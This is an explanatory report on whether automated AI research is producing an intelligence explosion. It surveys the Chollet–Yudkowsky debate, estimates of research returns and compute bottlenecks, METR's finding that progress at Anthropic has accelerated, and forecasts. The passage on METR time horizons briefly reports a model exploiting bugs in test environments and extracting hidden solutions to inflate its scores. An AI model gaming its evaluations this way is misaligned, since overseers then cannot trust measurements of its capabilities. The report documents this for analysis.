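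François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, and he doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also argued that most human problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, computers and mathematics. Because it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI, he concluded that a superhuman AI, like a single person, could not build a better one by itself.

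Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but argues that Chollet's conclusion holds only if it needs a lot of experience, gained slowly. His counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Human players built up their knowledge over many generations, and no one person could have rediscovered it all. AlphaGo Zero overtook them after three days of playing against itself.

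Go is an unusually favourable example, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and play millions of games quickly. A drug company cannot test a medicine that way. AI research falls in between, since its experiments run on computers but the largest take months. Chollet's argument therefore seems weaker for AI research than for medicine, and would be strongest for skills that a machine can learn only by interacting with people.

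Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so differences between people are little guide to what a very different mind could do.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree most directly about bottlenecks. Chollet writes that brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to wait for ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might be fifty times faster. The number is invented, but it's hard to believe that progress would be no faster at all.

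Chollet's best evidence is that science as a whole has advanced at a roughly steady rate while the number of scientists has soared. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent history and blames bureaucracy and the difficulty of coordinating many human brains. He cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who planned their moves together online. The match also poses a problem for Yudkowsky's side, because it fits Chan and colleagues' warning that mediocre researchers, however many, may be unable to replace one genius.

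In a later interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet agreed that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any problem-solving process. He still did not expect an intelligence explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. This position is more moderate than the title of his essay.

He also rates AI systems more highly than he did in 2017, when he described them as hyper-specialised. In a 2025 comment that Willison reproduces, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows at least some fluid intelligence. He designed that set of puzzles to test how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. In the comment, he did not withdraw his claim about bottlenecks.

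### Which argument supports which conclusion

| Argument | Conclusion it supports | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot improve its own learning methods | No acceleration | People must keep making the important advances |
| Intelligence depends on body and culture | No acceleration | AI research must require slow experience of the world |
| Ideas get harder to find | Temporary acceleration | Productivity must fall faster than the AI workforce grows |
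| Bottlenecks | Temporary acceleration | Nobody finds a way round the slow steps |
| Intelligence lags behind computing power | Temporary acceleration | More AI researchers must not make up for slow gains in ability |
| Physical limits and computational complexity | A ceiling | The limit must be close to human level to matter soon |

The complexity brake is missing from the table because Allen and Greaves used it to argue about when human-level AI would arrive, not about what would happen next.

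Even if ideas get harder to find and r is below 1, replacing a small human workforce with a huge artificial one speeds up research at first. With the invented values λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, r is 0.5, and a workforce a hundred times larger makes progress ten times faster. The pace then falls as ideas run out, but it returns to its original level only when algorithms have become a hundred times more efficient.

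There is now some evidence against the claim that there will be no acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders cannot check it fully.

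A sceptic can accept this result and still doubt that the acceleration will sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam agrees that AI already helps improve AI and expects very fast progress, but he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going.

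## Estimates of whether automated AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Naam's claim that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak is one of several attempts to measure it. In the growth equation, AI research can sustain its own acceleration if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Economists have several estimates of r for AI software, but most are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1. The estimates also don't settle how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow research, which could matter more than r.

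### The estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a newer estimate and cites one for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues.

| Source | What became more efficient | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
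|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | Not given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running AI models | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Not given | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

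Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and the other two are 95 per cent intervals. Ho and Whitfill also studied reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, and their interval for it is even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71.

Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast algorithms had improved. A similar comparison gives an r of about 5 for computer chips.

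Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique for training deep networks that owes much to work on computer vision. The measure of efficiency is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field and had to assume steady progress.

They therefore made another estimate from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 85 per cent a year and its spending on compute at about 130 per cent. They guess that compute takes two-thirds of the research budget, so total research effort grew at about 115 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency grew at about 110 per cent, which makes r about 0.96. The earlier measure of effort had put r for language models well above 1. The new method has a similar flaw, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research.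 Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, and including it would raise r.

Tadepalli objects that most estimates measure efficiency by the compute needed to train a model, although the number of AI researchers a company can use depends on the compute needed to run one. Tadepalli gives most weight to the falling price of getting a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. Because that evidence covers only a few models over a short period, Tadepalli also draws on three older studies of training.

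### What Chan and colleagues infer

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's values to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

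This result requires r to stay at that level and nothing else to slow progress. It also depends on a λ of 1.40, which is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while duplicated work should keep λ at or below 1. With r still at 1.39, the same calculation gives about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. However, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in pace when millions of AI researchers first join a few thousand people.

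Both the jump and the later acceleration are far outside the conditions in which economists have tested the equation. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones designed it for economies whose research effort grows by a few per cent a year. The equation doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, so an infinite number of them would make infinite progress instantly. In reality, they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

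### Whether AI must also take over more tasks

Chan and colleagues' calculation begins once AI does all the research, while Tadepalli's model covers the period when people still do part of it and adds a second condition. For acceleration to continue, AI systems have to become cheaper to run, which enlarges the workforce, and they also have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Otherwise those tasks limit the speed of research, however many AI researchers there are.

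Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking over tasks from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. If a longer horizon lets AI do all the shorter tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. At that rate, the central estimate is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1 for AI research to sustain its own acceleration. But the estimate assumes that tasks of the same length are equally easy for AI, and METR's test tasks are tidier than real research.

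Tadepalli then drew every uncertain input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and on a model that omits compute for experiments, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of the draws, which is a more robust finding.

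### Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute

In a software-only explosion, with no new chips, automated researchers might work around limited computing power by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. But new ideas might eventually require tests that use a lot of computing power, leaving most of the extra researchers waiting for chips to become free.

Ho and Whitfill work out an intermediate case, in which additional researchers always help but compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Doubling the number of researchers without adding compute then raises effort by only 26 per cent. This assumption divides every estimate of r by three, which lowers the figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all the central estimates below 1.

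In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can replace compute. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a company will usually buy more compute per researcher. The percentage increase is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and the test of whether r exceeds 1 still applies. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute limits research effort however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could cause an explosion.

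They found a σ of 2.58 when they measured raw compute. But results from a small model may not hold for a much larger one, so they also counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

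The answers differ because compute got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages double and the largest training run uses ten times as much compute. A full-size experiment then costs five times as much. Suppose the company also starts to spend a larger share of its budget on compute. If we count raw compute, the company is shifting its spending toward something that got cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. If we count full-size experiments, it is shifting its spending toward something whose price rose even faster than wages, as buyers do when they have no alternative.

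Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent.

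An incorrect ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but a changing one could distort both results. This is a particular problem for the count of full-size experiments, because a constant ratio means that each company could run the same number every year. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate could be badly wrong. Most of their checks gave similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ for raw compute fell below 1, to 0.89.

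Which of the two counts to use depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues note that developers already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and more research could improve these methods.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* gives another reason for optimism: better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient too. This helps if raw compute is what matters. But as Chan and colleagues point out, it doesn't increase the number of full-size experiments, because the same improvement makes the largest models more powerful for their compute and so raises the standard an experiment has to match.

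A compute bottleneck that is severe in economic theory could still allow an extraordinary acceleration in practice before it takes effect. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives an example with a σ of about 0.83, where even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold.

A reader commenting on Davidson's essay argued that the ratio of researchers to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson came to think that a bottleneck this strong was unlikely if raw compute is the right measure, but found the argument less persuasive for near-frontier experiments. The dispute therefore still depends on which measure is right, as it did with Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

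### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

Past progress may also overstate what better algorithms can do without more chips. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Tadepalli summarises, retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the scale of leading models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help large training runs more than small ones, leaving a factor of about 2.6 that was independent of scale.

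The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the best-known example. It greatly improves large models but does much less for small ones. Researchers who compare models from different years may therefore credit the algorithm with an improvement that also required the growth in compute, which would make r look too high.

The possible error is large. A 2.6-fold gain over eleven years is about 9 per cent a year, and dividing this by Tadepalli's figure for growth in staff gives an r of only about 0.1. That is too pessimistic for a company that stopped buying chips today, because the company would keep its present scale and every improvement that works at that scale. Its further progress would depend on whether the next improvements needed even more compute.

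Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with an invented formula in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available compute. But they suggest this might not happen. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they looked for them, expecting compute to grow. If the stock of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that use it better, as academic researchers with small budgets already do.

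### Whether today's AI is close to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI systems already improve AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without added people, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

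Their feedback loop has three links:

1. More research effort improves algorithmic efficiency. They take r to be 1, so 1 per cent more effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient.
2. Better algorithms raise capability. They estimate a gain of 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, so a 1 per cent improvement adds 0.065 points.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort. Nobody has measured this link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

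The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three links' strengths is greater than 1. The first two are 1 and 6.5, so the third has to be greater than about 0.154, which means each ECI point has to add more than about 15 per cent to research effort. At the threshold, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. This increases research effort by 1 per cent, which produces another 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Above the threshold, each gain in efficiency leads to a larger one.

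Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent experience, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. With continuous compounding, reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

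The conclusion is sensitive to r:

| r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Would 9 per cent be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | No |
| 1 | 15% | No |
| 1.5 | 10% | No, but only just |
| 1.89 | 8% | Yes |

The loop passes the threshold at an r of about 1.8, below Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models. If that estimate and the engineers' reports were both correct, self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun.

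Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study of the main stage of training. A newer estimate covering all software improvements is tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2.1. The effort figure is partly a guess, because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets. OpenAI says the share of its research compute running coding agents for its own staff grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower.

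The 6.5 figure comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. It assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute does, which Gundlach and colleagues' results call into question.

The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Engineers estimated it themselves in a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Engineers' work is also only part of research effort, which includes experiments. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same range.

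An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If the first eight points had each added 3 per cent to research effort, the last eight would each have had to add about 14 per cent to make the total fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. Their calculation is modest evidence that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but it gives little reason to expect that this will still be true a year or two later.

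### Growth spurts

Automated AI research could pass the threshold for sustaining its own acceleration and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for an acceleration that ends when the part of research that AI cannot speed up becomes the limit.

Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, and half of these go to a process that AI can improve. When AI makes that process twice as efficient, the total falls to 75 units. The next doubling brings it to 62.5 and the one after that to 56.25. Even if AI improves that process faster and faster, the total can never fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double unless AI also learns to improve the other half.

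A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to the best possible. If a program uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve a great deal.

AI will probably help most where checking its results takes little compute. For example, it can quickly test whether a change makes a model run faster, but it may need a large training run to find out whether a new network design works at full size.

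Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' progress resembles a growth spurt on a small scale, although the experiment covers one narrow task and more capable agents might get further.

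Researchers need to know which algorithms are improving and how much further each can improve in order to tell a brief acceleration from a lasting one while it is happening.

### What the laboratories could measure

AI companies have, or could collect, most of the evidence that would settle these disputes:

- **How fast algorithms are improving.** Companies have published little about their training compute since 2024. Figures for several sizes of model would improve the estimates of r and show how far the gains depend on scale. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.
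- **Where the research money goes.** Cunningham and colleagues ask for the amounts spent on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and for the growth of each. They found no data at all on spending to run AI researchers.
- **How much a more capable model helps.** A randomised trial could compare researchers who use models with different ECI scores. This would replace the fourfold gain that engineers reported with a measurement.
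- **Whether researchers can replace compute.** A company could randomly give its teams different numbers of researchers and different amounts of compute. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of the extra people. The cheapest would ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.
- **Which parts of research AI speeds up.** Records of improvements to each kind of algorithm would help to distinguish a growth spurt from a lasting acceleration.
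- **How much progress comes from better data.** Ho and Whitfill propose controlled experiments that separate better algorithms from better training data. If most of the gains come from data, they would consider a software-only explosion less likely.

Outsiders can do some of this work with small models. But testing whether an improvement still works at the largest scale requires enough compute for a leading training run, which very few organisations have.

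## Whether AI research is already accelerating

The growth rate of AI capability should keep rising if each generation of AI systems helps build a better one, but stay level or fall if diminishing returns or bottlenecks outweigh this effect.

Curves of AI progress are hard to interpret because AI companies add chips and researchers every year. Progress can stay steady even as the returns on these additions weaken, and it may speed up only because spending rose. A new training method can also raise the growth rate once, whereas a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research should raise it repeatedly.

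### Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks, and an acceleration would bend that line upwards. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling in the length of software task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time.

Epoch AI found that the best score has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, and Epoch AI calculates that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Epoch AI also compared four measures of capability and found an acceleration in three, again driven by reasoning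 models. This pattern fits the arrival of a single new method better than it fits AI speeding up its own development.

Since then scores have risen at a nearly constant rate of about 15 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch rates it at 167, which is close to the same pace.

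METR's time horizons have grown even more impressively. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the length of programming task that successive models could complete: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new results, put growth at tenfold a year. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their compute, but can't keep doing so once it uses a lot.

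METR's chart cannot show whether that slowdown has begun. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so, as Lee warns, the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artefact. For the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only estimate a minimum of 16 hours, because just five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR estimates its horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how those runs are counted, and considers neither figure reliable.

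### The doubling inside Anthropic

The best evidence for an acceleration comes from a single company. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought that Anthropic might be starting one but that it was too early to tell. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he pointed out that the jump in capability with Claude Mythos was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

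Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's researchers. In September, it still rated its newest model, Mythos 5.1, well below its human researchers and engineers.

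METR published its assessment on 5 November, after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models and interviewing the company's staff. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

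The unreleased models are important to this result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's September estimate was at least 1.5, and that a later one, which excluded the newest internal models, was about 1.7. A sceptic looking only at public models could see a single step at Claude Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend, but Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't yet test those models themselves.

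Anthropic's scores could rise twice as fast while the best score from any company stayed close to its old line, partly because Anthropic was catching up. Epoch's scores for released models allow a rough comparison, in points a year:

| Best released model from | February 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 22 |
| Any company | 15 | 18 |

Anthropic held the record in February 2024 and again in June 2026, but in between it trailed GPT-5 by three points. That gap makes its earlier growth look slower and its later growth look faster. For the field as a whole, the speed-up is about 1.2-fold instead of 1.7-fold, and even that depends on when the later period starts. If it starts less than eight weeks earlier, with the release of GPT-5, the field's rate is again 15 points a year.

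METR attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which answers Todd's main doubt. Naam, however, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be partly right, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. But any acceleration that came from increases in those inputs reduces the share that can be attributed to AI.

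METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and says it is not confident in this conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis of where it stands against its policy. He also defended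 the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

Even if the pace of AI research has doubled, the feedback loop could still be too weak to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution was still below the threshold of 15 per cent more research effort per index point. Chan and colleagues also think that AI had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably close.

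### What the companies count

The companies also publish figures for how much of their work AI does. These have risen much faster than the benchmark scores, partly because they measure something different.

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code changes accepted into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By November the share was over 90 per cent, with engineers supervising, according to Moise (2026) in *Anthropic lansează Claude Fable 5.2*. The share is a poor guide to the pace of research. If Claude wrote all the code but engineers took as long to check it as they once took to write it, the share would be 100 per cent and the company would be no faster.

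The amount of code is more informative, but it still has to be converted into an estimate of research progress. METR (2026) considered researchers who used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code. In the simplest model, their overall output is multiplied by 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the multiple is between 2.3 and 2.7. These figures would be higher if AI also helped with the other half of the job, and lower if the new code took more lines than the old to do the same thing.

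Anthropic's second measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task under human supervision. Anthropic puts this share at under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution. Even accurate ratings would not show whether the tasks Claude leads are the ones that hold up progress. Staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work.

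Anthropic staff also estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. If everyone at Anthropic got 12 times as much done but progress only doubled, something else would have to be severely limiting research.

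OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene.

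By November, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The tests included finding out why an experiment had failed, writing faster programs for OpenAI's chips and training a small language model in less time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz describes a huge jump on the model-training test. Yet on Epoch's index, GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's latest model.

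### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI has also published how often its AI systems succeed at the tasks its staff give them. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam estimated from this record that the systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. The corresponding figure for Google is about 9 minutes.

A system can be an "intern" in OpenAI's sense and still fail one in five quarter-hour tasks, since OpenAI's definition doesn't require an 80 per cent success rate. But someone who extended the benchmark trend would have expected OpenAI's systems to manage tasks of almost nine hours, 33 times as long.

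A constant 33-fold gap would only delay an intelligence explosion. It equals about five doublings, which would take less than two years if the horizon doubles every four months. The trend is a better argument for Naam. The gap widened between June and October 2026, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed reliably grew much more slowly than the benchmark forecasts implied.

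This record is also imperfect, because researchers choose which tasks to give the models. If they give messier work to better models, the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay flat even as the models improve. The record is still more relevant than a benchmark, because it covers the work that AI must speed up to accelerate its own development.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting studies. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two studies are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been harsh on answers that differed from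 their own. Still, the agents failed at the parts of research beyond engineering, which figures for code don't measure.

Chan and colleagues cite more encouraging results. An automated system generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. In some settings, AI also predicts better than experts which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete, though they may need days. AI's research abilities are very uneven, and by Chan and colleagues' account of bottlenecks, the tasks it does badly could limit the speed of research as a whole.

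### Announcements that the singularity has begun

Several people in the industry say the singularity is already here. Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described "one crazy exponential" without a decisive tipping point. His description is close to Kurzweil's definition of the singularity as a period of very rapid change, and Altman has to choose the starting date himself, as Kurzweil did with 2045.

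In his earlier essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman claimed that humanity was past the "event horizon". The phrase recalls Vinge's view that nobody can predict what lies beyond that point, but Altman then predicted what AI would do in the following years. He also called AI's help to researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is much more modest than claiming an intelligence explosion.

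Elon Musk, who heads the AI company SpaceXAI, also claimed in July that the singularity had arrived. In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated it to 1 January 2026. That date makes sense only if the singularity is a period of time, because no machine of the kind Good or Vinge described appeared that day.

Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who also worked on Chan and colleagues' paper, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun in 2026. In May, according to The Decoder, he had put the chance of AI building its successors unaided at about 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028. He was therefore probably dating the singularity from when AI began to speed up its own development, with people still involved. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and said humanity was "in the foothills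 of the singularity".

These statements add little to the evidence. Vinge's definition requires greater-than-human intelligence, and systems that lose to experienced researchers at debugging don't clearly have it. The statements may well be true under the looser definitions, but then they mean little more than "AI is improving very fast." Most of the speakers also run companies that profit when people believe them.

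### What researchers and forecasters expect

Researchers were divided about an intelligence explosion before any of this happened. A survey of machine-learning researchers, published in 2017, presented the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents rated the chance that the argument is broadly correct:

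| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Respondents were similarly divided in later rounds in 2022 and 2023, with a majority giving the argument at least an even chance. The question is conditional, so the answers don't show when respondents expected AI to take over research. It also concerns all technology, so someone who expects AI research to speed up tenfold could reasonably answer "unlikely" because they expect medicine and manufacturing to follow more slowly.

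Forecasts of dates differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong records said 2047. These dates are late partly because the survey used a strict definition, under which AI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute warns that the median expert substantially underestimates progress, judging by recent benchmark results.

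At the other extreme, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described a rapid intelligence explosion beginning with automated programming. Mowshowitz thinks the doubling at Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario, and says a naive extrapolation would put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. Naam thinks progress is far behind the scenario. In its fast version, AI would by now complete software tasks that take a person months, over a hundred times longer than the tasks AI actually completes in his data.

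Both comparisons can be right, because Mowshowitz looks at the speed of research and Naam at the length of tasks that AI completes reliably by itself. Apparently AI can speed up research considerably while people still divide the work into small pieces and check the results. The scenario also bases its task lengths on METR's benchmark and predicts that AI will take longer to master real work.

Even specialists did not foresee the doubling. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one either. The speed-up was larger than they expected, which supports the case for an intelligence explosion, but forecasters who relied on the *AI 2027* task lengths overestimated progress.

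### The pauses of 2026

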